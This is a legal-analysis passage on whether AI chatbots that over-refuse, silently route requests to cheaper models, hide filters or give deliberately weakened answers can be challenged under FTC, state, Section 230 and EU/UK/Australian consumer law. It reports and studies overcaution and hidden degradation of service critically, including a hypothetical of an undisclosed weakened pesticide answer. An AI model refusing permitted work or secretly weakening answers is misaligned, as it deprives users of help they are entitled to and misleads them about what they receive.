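In *Unfairness, Reconstructed*, the legal scholar Luke Herrine describes informed choice as the main aim of federal consumer protection for four decades, and argues that regulators have recently begun to look beyond it. If the FTC looked beyond informed choice, it might care more about restrictions that users know about but dislike. It would still have to satisfy Section 5(n), under which an avoidable injury is not unfair.

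### Weighing prevented misuse against lost help

A company will usually defend an over-refusal by pointing out that the same filter stops dangerous requests. To assess that defense, the FTC would need to know how much misuse the filter prevents, and nobody has a reliable figure. In the example, subscribers lose about $10 million a year. The filter would offset that loss if it reduced the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A biological attack could cost far more than $10 billion, so even a very small reduction in risk might justify a filter that also blocks harmless requests.

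This argument is strong, but a company could use it to defend almost any restriction, because nobody can check the probability. The FTC could make more progress by comparing the filter with a narrower one. In August 2026, Anthropic revised its biology filter, which greatly reduced the number of questions that went to a weaker model. If the new filter stops dangerous requests as well as the old one did, the old filter's additional blocks brought no safety benefit.

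Anthropic could reply that it needed time to build the narrower filter, and that its only safe alternative in June was to withhold the model from everyone. The FTC's 1980 statement supports this reply, because it requires the agency to consider the burdens of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate. A broad filter might therefore be fair at launch but unfair a year later, if the company could have improved it cheaply and didn't.

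Beales similarly distinguishes between uses of the same technology. Telephone companies bill calls to the number they came from, and with hundreds of millions of transactions a day, some charges are wrong. He would tolerate those errors because entering a code before every call would be a greater nuisance. But he objects when adult entertainment and psychic lines use the same billing method, because the unauthorised charges then outweigh the convenience. The FTC could likewise judge a biology filter subject by subject. Blocking detailed questions about altering viruses may prevent enough harm to justify the mistaken refusals, but blocking questions about hay fever almost certainly doesn't.

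When a company restricts answers for other reasons, it has fewer benefits to weigh against the harm. If it quietly sends questions to a cheaper model, consumers benefit from the savings only when it lowers prices or improves the service. Orkin raised its fee without providing anything better, so the FTC found no benefit to customers. Beales also thinks the agency should not second-guess the market when harms and benefits are closely balanced. Since the FTC has the burden of proof, uncertainty about a safety filter will generally favour the company.

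### The strongest cases

An unfairness claim is most promising against a restriction that users cannot discover. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer had not warned buyers that its tractors could explode. Accidents were so rare, at less than 0.001%, that the FTC did not consider the silence deceptive. It still found the silence unfair, because the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost very little and buyers had no other way to learn of the danger.

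A hidden limit on an AI model resembles the tractor defect because the company could disclose it with little effort and users can't easily discover it. The injury is usually much milder, so the comparison works best when the limit weakens answers about medicine or safety. The company would also have to justify the secrecy separately from the restriction. It might say attackers could exploit a detailed description of the filter, but that is not a good reason to withhold a general notice that the filter exists.

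When a company withdraws a feature after customers have paid for it, the FTC can calculate their financial loss. Suppose a customer pays $200 for a year of a service that includes a research tool, and the company removes the tool in the second month. The customer can get a similar tool elsewhere only by paying again. Beales describes a comparable case against Philips, whose customers received promised rebates months late. They had already bought the product, so they could no longer avoid the loss by choosing another seller.

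*Orkin* supports such a claim, but Orkin's contracts did not allow it to raise the fee for the reasons it gave. An AI company whose terms let it change features would have a better defence, at least if customers could reasonably have known about those terms. The company could also argue that it removed the tool because people had started using it to plan attacks. Beales accepts that unforeseen events can justify a broken promise. Refunding customers for the unused months would also help the company's case. Good faith alone would not help, since the Eleventh Circuit treated Orkin's reliance on its lawyers' advice as irrelevant. A subscriber who pays monthly and can cancel within weeks would lose much less.

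In an emergency, a single refusal could cause serious physical harm. For example, a chatbot's toxicology filter might block a question from a farm worker who has been splashed with pesticide and needs to know what to do. If the refusal tells the worker to call a poison centre, they may lose only a few seconds. But if the model gives a deliberately weakened answer without saying so, the worker may follow it and delay proper treatment.

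The company would probably argue that the pesticide caused the injury. In *Neovi*, the website blamed the fraudsters, and the Ninth Circuit replied that more than one party can cause the same harm. But that website created and delivered the bad checks, whereas a chatbot that openly refuses has only failed to help. The FTC would have a stronger argument if the company had promoted the chatbot for health advice, or if the weakened answer made the injury worse.

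The remaining strong case is a refusal that depends on the user's race, religion or other protected characteristic. If a model explained tenants' rights to some users but declined when the user's name suggested a particular ethnic group, the people it refused could lose money or a home. They could not easily avoid this harm, because each would see only their own conversation and have no reason to suspect that the model answered others. It is also hard to think of a benefit that would outweigh the harm.

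The FTC may use civil rights statutes as evidence because they are formal, widely shared policy. The agency would still have to prove a substantial injury, since the insult of unequal treatment would not ordinarily be enough, and it would need measurements that don't yet exist. It also may not want to bring the case. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, complains that the FTC's 2026 proposal treats removing bias from AI systems as deceiving consumers.

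### Whether the injury is speech itself

In footnote 45 of that proposal, the FTC wrote that it "at this time takes no position" on whether the practices it describes are also unfair, so it could still argue later that they are. Sayyed calls this restraint sensible because an unfairness claim would be hard to prove. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that such a claim would probably be unconstitutional.

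An unfairness claim requires a substantial injury, and the center reasons that if the FTC complains about a chatbot's inaccurate or misleading answer, the answer itself is the injury. But the First Amendment protects most false statements, outside categories such as fraud and defamation. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about receiving the Congressional Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court rejected a general exception for falsehoods. The center concludes that an unfairness claim over a chatbot's answers would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

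That is a serious objection to a case about slanted answers, but many refusal cases could rest on a different injury. A subscriber who pays for a service and doesn't receive it has lost money. In *Orkin*, the injury consisted largely of higher costs for "services previously bargained for", and a customer whose research tool disappears has a similar complaint. The FTC could prove that loss from billing and usage records without judging whether any answer was true. It could do the same if a company substituted a cheaper model without notice or charged for a request that a filter blocked.

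The reply is weaker when the complaint concerns the content of an answer. If a chatbot avoids a political controversy, the FTC can't describe what the user lost without saying what the chatbot should have discussed. The company could compare itself to a newspaper, whose subscribers pay for the paper but cannot demand a particular article. An order to refund customers would interfere less with the company's choice of what to say than an order to answer their questions. However, it is still unsettled how far the First Amendment protects a model's outputs.

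## State attorneys general, private lawsuits and the immunity of online services

If the FTC doesn't act, a user may still be able to sue under a state consumer protection statute, and a state attorney general can investigate without waiting for a federal agency. But Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, gives online companies an immunity that has defeated many lawsuits over what they block or remove. It is unclear whether this immunity protects a company whose model declines to write something.

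### How state statutes differ from Section 5

States differ in whom they allow to sue. Under Missouri's Merchandising Practices Act, a private plaintiff must have bought or leased something mainly for personal, family or household use and lost money or property as a result. A user of a free chatbot would probably fail that test, but the attorney general could still sue over the chatbot.

Some states set a minimum payment. A customer who wins under section 349 of New York's General Business Law gets their actual loss or $50, whichever is greater. The minimum in Massachusetts is $25. These minimums would matter in a refusal case because the actual loss may be a few cents.

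In a class action, a few customers sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which can make a small loss worth a lawyer's time. New York courts don't allow class actions for the $50 minimum, but plaintiffs have been able to bring them in federal court since the Supreme Court's decision in *Shady Grove* (2010). Class members must also have enough in common, which is easier to show if they all saw the same advertisement than if one subscriber asked about viruses and another about a character in a novel.

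States also differ on whether a plaintiff must prove reliance, meaning that the customer believed a misleading statement and acted on it. New York does not require reliance under section 349, as long as the deceptive practice caused the loss. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs who call a practice fraudulent to show that they actually relied on the misleading statement, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Murphy v. Twitter, Inc.* (2021). The New York rule would help a subscriber whose answers a company had secretly weakened, because the subscriber may never have read anything the company wrote about its models.

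### Missouri's demands over a ranking of presidents

In the best-known state action over biased chatbot answers, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in July 2025 after chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Donald Trump last. Bailey considered this factually wrong, given Trump's support for Israel, and suggested that the companies were deceiving consumers by advertising their chatbots as neutral.

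This looks weak as a deception claim. A ranking of presidents is a judgment, and Bailey would have had to find an advertisement that promised something specific about such judgments. But his requests were broad. He asked whether the companies had trained their systems to treat political viewpoints differently, and he demanded all internal records on how they selected, curated or censored inputs. A state that suspected a hidden restriction could ask for similar records.

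The Jerusalem Post reported that Bailey described the rankings as censorship. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* argues that his real complaint was that the companies did not censor their models enough on the subject of Trump. That seems right. A company could avoid the dispute by training its chatbot not to rank presidents, so an investigation like this may well lead to more refusals.

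As of early December 2026, the letters appear to have led to no lawsuit, settlement or published finding. Catherine Hanaway is now attorney general, and her office lists the announcement under old press releases on its website.

Other states have mostly pursued the opposite complaint, that chatbots answer too much. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, counted eight states that were suing OpenAI or planning to, under consumer fraud acts or over misleading statements about safety. The Arizona Attorney General's Office describes one of these suits in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

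An earlier investigation could also produce evidence about refusals. In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026), which quotes The Wall Street Journal. The subpoena covers company policies, deep learning models and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Records on those subjects might show how OpenAI decides what its models should decline.

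### Customers' suits over reduced service

No customer appears to have sued an AI company simply because its model declined to answer a question. The nearest cases concern subscribers who got less service than they expected. Of these, *Kahn*, the dispute over Anthropic's Max plans, has gone furthest. Anthropic argued that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. But the plaintiffs could point to emails in which the company allegedly told subscribers how much weekly use to expect from each model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*.

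Constantin reported that the judge allowed claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation to continue. The judge dismissed the claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, along with a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period. The plaintiffs may amend the dismissed claims. For now, the ruling suggests that customers whose service is reduced partway through a subscription are better off arguing that the company broke a promise than that the change was unfair.

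The plaintiffs in *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* also sued under a third California statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act. The judge rejected Anthropic's argument that a Claude subscription is neither a good nor a service under the Act. He let Solomon Smith's claim proceed but dismissed Karl Kahn's because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Many of the biologists, security researchers and developers most affected by refusals use AI for work, so the people with the largest losses may have trouble using a statute written for consumers.

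Other subscribers have brought similar complaints, including a class action over the advertised usage of Anthropic's top plan, which Tate (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*. The Pascual case concerns the decline in Claude's service in spring 2026. Shopifreaks notes that Anthropic had already reset customers' allowances and later raised its limits. Those steps may reduce what the company owes, but they didn't refund customers for the weeks when the service was worse.

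### Why the social-media plaintiffs lost

Courts have much more experience with people who sue social-media companies for blocking their posts. The comparison with AI refusals is imperfect because these plaintiffs wanted to reach an audience rather than get an answer. But they too argued that a company had promised openness and then imposed restrictions.

The plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit's *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020) was a conservative nonprofit that makes educational videos. YouTube had described itself as committed to a community "where everyone's voice can be heard". It then made several dozen of the group's videos unavailable in Restricted Mode, a setting that hides mature content and that 1.5–2% of users had on. It also stopped advertisements on some videos.

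The group's first claim, that YouTube had violated its freedom of speech, failed because the First Amendment restricts the government and YouTube is a private company. An executive had told Congress that YouTube was a neutral public forum, but the court held that a company cannot turn its property into a public forum by calling it one. A user's First Amendment claim over a chatbot's refusal would fail for the same reason.

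The second claim was false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that businesses use against misleading commercial promotion. The Ninth Circuit held that YouTube's moderation policies explained a tool to users and did not promote the service. It dismissed the broader statements about free speech as puffery. The notice that each video was unavailable in Restricted Mode was true and implied nothing false about the video. LGBTQ creators who sued over the same setting lost for similar reasons, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *LGBTQ content creators false advertising claims against YouTube fail*.

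An AI company could use *Prager* to argue that its published rules for model behaviour are not advertising. That argument may work under the Lanham Act, but ordinary consumers can't sue under that Act. State consumer statutes and Section 5 are not limited to advertising, so a false statement on a help page can still be covered.

*Murphy* tested contract and consumer claims more directly. Meghan Murphy, a journalist with about 25,000 followers, posted messages critical of transgender women. Twitter removed several for violating its hateful conduct policy and permanently suspended her account in November 2018. She pointed to Twitter's promises, including promises not to censor content except in limited circumstances, to give 30 days' notice of changes to its terms and not to apply those changes retroactively. Twitter's chief executive had also told Congress that the company did not consider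 political viewpoints when enforcing its rules.

The California Court of Appeal held that Section 230 barred the whole suit, and added that each claim would have failed without it.

| Murphy's claim | Why it failed under California law |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Twitter's terms let it suspend accounts "for any or no reason" and without liability |
| Promissory estoppel, which can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on | Relying on general statements was unreasonable when the terms contradicted them |
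| Unfair business practice | She had not shown that the terms were unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided |
| Fraudulent business practice | Reasonable people would not take Twitter's praise of free speech as a promise never to restrict posts |

The last two claims, both under the Unfair Competition Law, had a further defect. Murphy wrote for a living and said she depended on Twitter, but she did not allege that she had lost any income. Under Twitter's terms, she owned her posts but not her account or followers.

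A paying AI subscriber would have a stronger case on two of these points. The subscriber has spent money, which makes an economic loss easier to show. The court also thought it reasonable for Twitter to limit its liability partly because the service was free, so a company that charges $200 a month has a weaker argument for a term that lets it withhold the service for no reason and keep the money.

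### When a specific promise survives

Plaintiffs have done better when they could identify a specific promise or factual claim by the company. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a Yahoo employee had personally promised a woman that the company would take down false profiles of her, and the Ninth Circuit allowed her to sue on that promise. In *Demetriades v. Yelp* (2014), a restaurant operator challenged Yelp's statements about how accurately its software filtered reviews. A California appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect these statements because they were Yelp's own specific factual claims. A company's false claim about how rarely its AI filter blocks harmless questions would be similar.

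In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230(c)(1) did not bar contract claims by users who had lost money to fraudulent advertisements on Facebook. The users relied on a line in Facebook's terms promising to take appropriate action against harmful content, and the court found that Meta's duty came from that promise, not from its role as a publisher. The court held that Section 230(c)(1) did bar the users' claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, because those claims depended on Meta's role as a publisher.

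When the case returned to the trial court, the judge found a plausible breach. *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions* also quotes the judge's reasoning that Meta might have acted in bad faith even if it had kept its promise literally. *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* objects that the appeals court's focus on duties "answers no questions" and leaves judges free to rearrange the earlier cases as they like.

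That criticism has some merit, because *Calise* is hard to reconcile with *Murphy*. The promise of "appropriate action" in *Calise* is at least as vague as Twitter's statement that it will not censor posts except in limited circumstances, yet only the promise in *Calise* could support a contract claim. State courts in California don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on federal law, so the outcome may depend on where a customer sues.

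The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *Bride v. YOLO Technologies* (2024), a case about an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban users who harassed others. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Recognizes Section 230 Not a Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card* (2024) explains that the court let the misrepresentation claims proceed but not the claims that the app was badly designed.

*Barnes*, *Calise* and *Bride* all concern companies that promised to remove or punish more than they did, but the courts' reasoning does not seem to be limited to such promises. If a company can be bound by a promise to block scams, it can presumably also be bound by a promise to give paying customers the model they selected.

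### Section 230(c)(1) and text that a model writes

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, in which a New York court held that an online service could be liable for defamation in users' posts because it had edited its bulletin boards. The decision gave companies a reason not to moderate. Under subsection (c)(1), nobody may treat a provider as the "publisher or speaker" of information from someone else, and a separate provision blocks state-law claims inconsistent with that rule.

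A company using this defence has to show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the plaintiff is treating it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from another "information content provider". A chatbot company can probably meet the first requirement, since many people reach its servers over the internet. The second requirement covers decisions to remove material as well as to publish it, so Twitter could invoke it over Murphy's deleted posts.

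The third requirement is the most difficult. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and a developer seems at least partly responsible for an answer its model composes. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes a court's reasoning that fraudulent advertisements came from Meta as well as from the scammers if Meta was sufficiently involved in creating or developing them. A chatbot that writes an entire reply is usually more involved than a tool that helps an advertiser.

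On this reading, (c)(1) does not cover a refusal, because the message declining the request is the company's own content, as the missing answer would have been. Bailey relied on a similar distinction in his letters to the four AI companies, when he warned that the federal safe harbour might not cover companies that create their own content. If his argument is right, a company never had the immunity for text that its model wrote, whether or not the answers were biased.

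The other reading focuses on the source of the information. A model learns from text that other people wrote, and many chatbots also search the web and summarise what they find. A company could argue that leaving a web page out of a chatbot's answer is the same choice as leaving it out of search results. This argument is plausible for quotations and links, but much less so for a biology explanation that the model would have written in its own words.

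The company might also argue that the user is the other provider. In *Murphy*, the blocked posts counted as information from someone else even though their author was the plaintiff. By analogy, a novelist who uploads a chapter and asks for edits has supplied the text that the model declines to edit. But the novelist's complaint is that the company failed to do work the novelist had paid for, which has little to do with publishing.

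### Section 230(c)(2)(A) and good-faith restrictions

Subsection (c)(2)(A) looks like a better fit. It protects a provider from liability for voluntary, good-faith action to restrict access to material that it "considers to be obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable". The material may be lawful, and it doesn't have to come from someone else. In *Murphy*, the California Court of Appeal followed *Barnes* in reading (c)(2) as additional protection for providers that can't use (c)(1) because they helped develop the content. That reading was not essential to the result, since Twitter had told the trial court that it was not relying on (c)(2).

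An AI company would argue that instructions for making a weapon are objectionable, that its model can produce them, and that a filter restricts their availability. Since the statute's test is what the provider considers objectionable, a court would not have to agree with the company's judgment. This reading fits the purpose of Section 230, because Congress wanted companies to screen harmful content without fear of lawsuits.

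A user could reply that a company can restrict access only to material that exists. A filter that stops a finished answer before it reaches the screen fits those words fairly well. A model that declines from the start has written nothing to restrict, so the protection might depend on an engineering choice that users can't see. A court might find that result too arbitrary and decide that "availability" includes content a model could produce on request.

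The word "objectionable" also makes the immunity harder to apply to over-refusal. Anthropic presumably did not consider an explanation of mitochondria objectionable when it gave Fable 5's biology filter such a wide safety margin. It could answer that it restricted a category it considered dangerous and acted in good faith while it built a better filter. That argument is reasonable for an announced filter during its first months, but good faith would be harder to defend if the company hid the filter or left it unchanged for years after a narrower one became practical.

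In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit put some limit on the word "objectionable", holding that a maker of security software could not apply it to a competitor's program in order to hurt the competitor. By similar reasoning, a company that restricts answers to save money would have difficulty claiming immunity under Section 230(c)(2)(A).

| Restriction | Defence under (c)(1) | Defence under (c)(2)(A) |
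|---|---|---|
| A search chatbot leaves out an article it considers hateful | Plausible, because someone else wrote the article | Plausible |
| A filter blocks weapon instructions that the model has written | Weak, because the model wrote them | Fairly strong |
| A model declines from the start to write the instructions | Weak | Uncertain, because nothing exists to restrict |
| A company secretly sends questions to a cheaper model | Weak | Very weak, because cost is not an objection to the content |

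A court could accept one of these defences and still let a customer sue over false claims about the product, because such a suit doesn't require holding the company liable for the restriction itself. The remedy the customer seeks may also matter. Murphy wanted Twitter to restore her account and drop the policy, and the court saw her suit as an attack on Twitter's editorial decisions. A subscriber who asks for a refund, rather than an order making the AI answer, gives the court less reason to see the suit that way.

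### Terms of service, arbitration and class waivers

Even if Section 230 does not bar a customer's claim, the contract might. Companies commonly reserve the right to change a service, decline requests or close accounts. Courts routinely enforce such terms, and *Murphy* shows that they can defeat a claim based on general statements elsewhere. They are less effective against a specific promise about what a plan includes, at least early in a case, since the contract claim in *Kahn* survived. Courts also read a duty of good faith into most contracts, and that duty may limit a company that uses a broad right to change its service as a way to avoid delivering what it sold.

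Many consumer contracts also require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a court. They often add a class waiver, so each customer must bring a separate claim. The Supreme Court upheld this combination in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). OpenAI's US terms of use from December 2024 included both provisions, although new users had 30 days to opt out of arbitration.

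An arbitration clause does not bind an attorney general, who never agreed to it, and it may not protect companies that are not party to it. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft could not force ChatGPT users to arbitrate their claims over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, although the judge dismissed their antitrust claim. Similarly, a user who agrees to arbitrate with an app's maker may not have to arbitrate with the developer of the model the app uses.

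Plaintiffs' lawyers have also learned to file thousands of individual arbitrations at once. The company usually has to pay a fee for each, and that fee can be many times the amount in dispute.

### What one refused answer is worth

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, makes 100 requests and gets one refusal. If every request is worth the same, the lost answer is worth 20 cents. A court might award nothing if the contract promised access to the service rather than a reply to every question.

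A silent downgrade gives the subscriber a better way to measure the loss, which is the difference between the price of the product advertised and the value of the product delivered. If a company charges $20 a month but secretly sends 10% of requests to a model it sells separately for $5 a month, the subscriber has overpaid by 10% of the $15 difference, or $1.50 a month. That adds up to $18 a year.

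| Measure | One subscriber | A class of one million |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the price for one refused answer | 20 cents | $200,000 |
| Overpayment for a year of silent downgrades | $18 | $18 million |
| New York's fixed minimum | $50 | $50 million |

The last row applies only if every member of the class can prove a deceptive practice and an injury. A customer who was openly refused would usually be unable to prove the deceptive practice, so the fixed minimum mainly helps people who were silently restricted or relied on a false advertisement.

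Losses could be larger if a model stopped halfway through a job, causing a developer to miss a deadline and lose a $50,000 contract. In a contract claim, the developer would have to show that the AI company could have foreseen this kind of loss when it sold the subscription and that switching to another model would not have prevented it. Business customers may also have agreed to a cap on damages, often tied to what they paid for the service.

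A customer who lost 20 cents and can't join a class action has no financial reason to sue. An attorney general has more leverage, because civil penalties don't depend on what each customer lost. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation when the state sues.

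## Refusal as a defective service in European, British and Australian law

A subscriber in the European Union, Britain or Australia may have a claim over a refusal even if the company never misled anyone, because all three have laws that set a minimum standard for what businesses supply to consumers. If a service falls below that standard, the customer can ask the company to fix the service or refund some of the money, as with faulty goods. The dispute is then mostly about whether a buyer could reasonably expect the model to do the task, and a notice that appears only when the model declines doesn't settle that question.

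### The EU's two tests

The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive. Member states had to write its rules into their own law, so a French subscriber would rely on the French Consumer Code. The directive covers any service that lets a consumer create, process, store or access digital data. It doesn't mention AI, but *AI regulation in B2C contracts for the supply of digital content* (Jacquemin, 2023) concludes that AI systems should normally fall within it. The directive excludes contracts for healthcare and financial services. It also excludes customers who buy for their trade or profession, though member states can choose to protect them.

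Users of free chatbots are often covered as well. The directive applies when a consumer provides personal data instead of money, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. Training a new model on users' conversations is a different purpose. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six AI services as they stood in November 2025. Five of the services' terms stated that the provider would train on conversations unless users opted out. All six also allowed other uses, such as research and analytics, so a user who opts out of training may still be providing data instead of money.

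A service must pass two tests. It must match the contract, including any description of its functions. It must also be fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of that type, and have the features that are normal for the type and that consumers may reasonably expect, taking advertising into account. According to the directive's introductory recitals, the second test protects consumers whose contracts set very low standards.

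AI contracts fit that description. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six services clearly described its features in its terms or gave any assurance of quality, and all six disclaimed warranties. Similar terms helped Twitter defeat Meghan Murphy's claims in the United States. In the EU, a term that takes away the consumer's rights under the directive is not binding.

The second test depends on what other products do. If most chatbots explain how mitochondria work, one that declines probably fails the test. But if every company blocked the subject, a consumer could hardly call an answer normal. For some requests, such as the protein-design tasks that Weidener and colleagues tested, models differ so widely that there may be no normal rate of refusal.

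One mistaken refusal is unlikely to make a service defective. Under the recitals, short interruptions count as a defect only if they are more than negligible or recur, and a court might treat refusals the same way.

### Known limits and later changes

A company can sell a service that falls below the normal standard if it tells the consumer about the particular shortcoming before the contract begins and the consumer "expressly and separately" accepts it. The consumer can accept by ticking a box, but a sentence in the general terms is not enough. In a similar example in the recitals, a software licence forbids the buyer to use features that such products usually have, and the seller is liable unless the buyer separately agreed to go without them.

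An AI company could therefore ask new subscribers to tick a box stating that the assistant doesn't discuss viruses. A box stating that it "may decline some requests" would probably be too vague, since the consumer has to accept a particular departure from the standard. Jacquemin adds that courts should read this exception strictly. He argues that consumers cannot accept an unpredictable output in advance, because it doesn't exist when they sign up. The same argument would apply to an over-refusal that the company didn't foresee.

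Article 19 of the directive lets a company make changes during a subscription that aren't needed to keep the service up to standard, provided the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice. The consumer then has 30 days to cancel free of charge, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

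The terms of all six services that Pandit and colleagues studied allowed changes without notice. The researchers consider such terms potentially unfair under a separate EU directive on consumer contracts, which lists terms that let a supplier alter a product "without a valid reason". They also argue that a reason should count as valid only if the change benefits the consumer. That seems too strict for safety measures, which often protect other people, and the directive doesn't require that the consumer benefit.

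### How Britain and Australia differ

The British *Consumer Rights Act 2015* has similar tests for digital content, which includes software supplied through the cloud, according to the Act's official notes. The content must be of satisfactory quality, match its description and suit any purpose the consumer made known before buying. But these rules generally cover only content supplied for a price, so someone who uses a free chatbot and provides only data in return has no claim under them.

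British law also makes it easier for a company to exclude a known limit. The company only has to draw the consumer's attention specifically to the limit before the sale, and the consumer doesn't have to accept it separately. Later changes are harder, because a company that described a main characteristic of the product before the sale can't change that description unless the consumer expressly agrees. The contract may allow updates, but the updated product must still match the original description. According to the official notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, fresh agreement may be unnecessary if the original information already described the particular change.

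In Australia, the first problem is to classify the product as a good or a service. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) explains that the law has different guarantees for each, and that a single transaction can't be both. In the computer games case *ACCC v Valve* (2016), the Federal Court held that downloaded software is a good, although other data supplied with it may not be. A chatbot that runs on the company's own servers may be closer to a service.

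The answer matters because goods must do everything that people commonly use them for, while the guarantees for services are narrower. A service provider must use due care and skill, which Redfern Legal Centre's *Consumer Guarantees and the Australian Consumer Law* describes as work at least as good as that of a competent person with average skills and experience. The service must also be fit for any purpose that the customer stated beforehand or the business said it would serve. If a chatbot is a service, a user who never mentioned biology and saw no advertising about it would have a weaker claim.

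Australian law gives more protection to people who use AI at work. The guarantees generally cover business purchases under A$100,000, and the Treasury gives the example of a small firm that pays A$1,000 a month for a chatbot. A biologist or security researcher whose work a filter disrupts could rely on these guarantees, but might not count as a consumer in the EU.

### A writing assistant that stops writing crime fiction

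Suppose a hobby writer pays 240 euros, pounds or Australian dollars in advance for a year's subscription to an AI writing assistant. The company's sales page promises help with fiction in every genre. The assistant writes her murder scenes for six months. Then the company updates it without warning, and it refuses all crime fiction, telling her that it no longer writes about violent crime.

She has a good claim in all three places because the product no longer does what the sales page described, even though the refusal is honest. In the EU she can add that other writing assistants still produce crime fiction and that she never separately accepted the limit. In Britain she can rely on the rule that an updated product must match its original description. In Australia the sales page helps even if the assistant is a service, because the company said what the service was fit for.

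| Place | What she can ask for first | What she can ask for if that fails | Whether she can end the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Restoration of crime fiction within a reasonable time, free of charge | A price reduction | Yes, unless the company proves that the defect is minor |
| Britain | Repair or replacement | A price reduction, up to the full price | Not for this breach, though she may claim damages |
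| Australia, minor failure | A fix, refund or new supply, at the company's choice | Depends on the case | Not usually |
| Australia, major failure | Cancellation with a refund, or a lower price, at her choice | Not applicable | Yes |

The EU company need not restore the function if doing so would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. Switching off a filter may cost little, but retraining a model for a few novelists could cost a great deal. The writer could then ask for a price reduction. If the update removed 40% of the service's value, she would get back €8 a month, or €48 for the remaining six months. If she ended the contract, she would get back €120, the full price of those six months. A user who paid only with data can't get a price reduction, so their main remedy is to have the service fixed.

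In Australia, a failure is major if a reasonable consumer who knew about it would not have bought the service. Someone who writes only crime novels probably would not have bought a writing assistant knowing about its refusals, but a court might decide that a typical buyer of a general writing assistant would have. If the failure is minor, the company may offer to supply the service again. Some respondents to the Treasury's review questioned whether this remedy makes sense when the fault lies in the algorithm, since the same model would presumably refuse again.

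The company's best argument in the EU is that Article 19 permitted the change. That argument would fail in this example because the company gave no notice. If the company had given proper notice and the contract had included a valid reason for the change, its position would be much stronger, although the writer could still leave and recover the unused part of her payment. It is unclear whether a change that follows Article 19 may take a service below the normal standard. The directive requires the service to meet that standard for the whole contract, but a right to leave after a harmful change would have little purpose if harmful changes were never allowed.

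An open refusal is fairly easy to prove because the user can save the conversation. The Australian Treasury says a consumer seeking a remedy under the guarantees has to show that the product malfunctioned, but not why. If the assistant instead wrote deliberately dull murder scenes, the user's claim would be much harder to prove. The British notes exclude subjective judgements of artistic value from the test of quality. In the EU the company has to prove that a continuing service met the standard during the contract, but according to the recitals the consumer must first provide evidence of a defect.

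The claim is strongest for a paying EU consumer who loses an advertised function without notice while competing products still offer it. It is weak for someone who gets an occasional mistaken refusal from a general chatbot. According to the British notes, reasonable buyers expect some bugs in complex software, and a company could describe scattered over-refusals as bugs, though hardly a ban on a whole genre.

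### When the law requires a restriction

A company has a good defence if the law requires it to refuse. The EU's test of normal purposes takes existing law into account, and Jacquemin thinks consumers may reasonably expect a chatbot not to produce illegal content. If the directive conflicts with another EU law on a specific subject, the other law prevails.

However, few laws require a model to refuse harmless requests. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, but fiction about murder is normally legal. The Act's strictest duties, such as assessing wider risks to society, apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that most generative AI products fall outside that group because they don't typically spread information to the public as platforms do. The company might instead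 cite the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. That duty could support a filter against weapons instructions, but it lets companies largely choose how to reduce the risks, and it would be a poor justification for refusing to write detective stories.

Even a real legal duty to restrict a model may not protect the company from having to refund part of the price. Suppose the contract promised a function that a new law then prohibited. The company could not restore the function, but the directive allows a consumer to ask for a lower price or end the contract when a defect is impossible to fix. National rules on events beyond a company's control might change that result.

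### Misleading omissions and recent enforcement

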